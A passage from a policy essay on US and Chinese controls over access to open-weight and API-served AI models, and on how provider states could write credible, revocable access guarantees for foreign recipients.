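In June, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that a US interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, the US trade blacklist, but that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. In late July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that some Chinese technology companies would almost certainly be listed. By mid-October no developer of open-weight models had been listed, and Zhou described a narrower policy of procurement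 bans, technical defences against distillation and support for American competitors.

Pressure has continued in Congress. In a report on 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party called Chinese open weights a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent. They recommended building an American alternative, finding out where Chinese models are running, and setting lasting rules with allies. Smalley (2026) notes that the report criticises Airbnb and DoorDash, among others, for using the models. By contrast, Dille (2026) reported on 2 December that the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, had urged Congress to preserve access to open-weight models.

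An American blacklisting could make American cloud companies unwilling to host the model and American websites unwilling to distribute it, though it would not erase a copy already stored on a server in Nairobi. The United States could also ask allies to keep Chinese models out of government systems, as it did with Huawei's equipment. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise states to store the weights themselves and own enough computing power to run them.

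China's government has sent mixed signals about foreign access to the country's AI models. In July, Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss curbing this access for their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to a CNAS commentary (2026). Nine days after the Reuters report, President Xi Jinping praised open-source AI and presented China as a provider of public goods, according to the Atlantic Council. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) reconcile the two positions. They expect China to release basic models freely, review leading ones for security risks, and keep the most sensitive at home.

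China's draft export rules, published on 16 October, fit that description. They would prohibit exporting the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, critical infrastructure or core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The rules would also cover running models abroad if they contain restricted technology, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). They would exempt API access and technology that is already public, and simplify licensing for open-source exports. Public consultation closed on 15 November.

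The draft does not affect existing downloads, so the risk is to later versions. If Beijing kept its strongest models closed but let foreigners use them through an API, Chinese developers would offer the same revocable access as American ones. China does, however, have reasons to keep publishing weights. Cheung and Wang point out that open weights help to offset the country's shortage of computing power and give its chipmakers models to design for. The evidence suggests that open weights protect a recipient well against a sudden cutoff lasting months, but much less well against exclusion lasting years.

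### What if the model proves dangerous?

A provider state has a serious objection to these guarantees. An unbreakable promise would bind it even after someone discovered that the model could help to build a weapon or disable a power grid, and testing before release does not find every danger. Tech Policy Press notes that American officials feared groups in China would use models in these ways. The recipient's government may also change. If the army seized power and took over the health ministry, few people would want the provider to be bound by its promise to the previous minister.

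Releasing a model's weights openly means losing control of it, as even NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a joint statement by technology companies in favour of publishing weights, concedes. An unconditional guarantee of API access would be less risky, because the developer could still repair the model. But the provider state would probably break that guarantee in an emergency, and recipients know this, so they would not believe it.

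A more credible agreement would keep the power to revoke access but narrow the grounds for using it. It could limit them to a serious breach by the recipient, theft of the model, or evidence that safeguards have failed in a dangerous way, which would exclude a dispute over tariffs. In June, as Tech Policy Press observed at the time, the public learned the order's scope and the reasons for it mostly second-hand, so foreign customers could not tell what would restore their access. With a written list of grounds, they would at least know what the provider had to show.

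The agreement could also protect particular users. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend schemes that preserve access for allied cyber agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and incident responders when a government restricts it for everyone else. The late-June exemptions were an improvised version of such a scheme, but they put American organisations first.

Perhaps the most useful change would be to guarantee a level of service instead of a particular model. Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout the June shutdown. A provider could promise that the recipient will keep a model from the previous generation, whatever happens to the newest one. This would weaken the provider's security only slightly, because open-weight models reach a similar level within months. Hospitals would lose some quality but could stay open. Cyber defenders would lose more, so they would need the separate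 exemption.

The two states could agree to time-limited suspensions of access to the newest model. If the provider found a dangerous flaw, it could cut off access immediately for 14 days. To extend the suspension, it would have to show its evidence to a small panel of security-cleared members from both states. If the panel found no valid reason for the suspension, the provider would have to restore access or pay compensation from money deposited in advance, and a custodian could release a stored copy of the older model.

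The provider could still defy the panel, and might refuse to show it the best evidence for fear of revealing an intelligence source. But defiance would be easier to recognise. Under the broad powers that Washington used in June, a foreign customer has little way of telling a safety measure from political pressure. If the provider had agreed to specific grounds and a deadline, and then kept the model switched off without meeting either, every other recipient would have reason to look for a new supplier.
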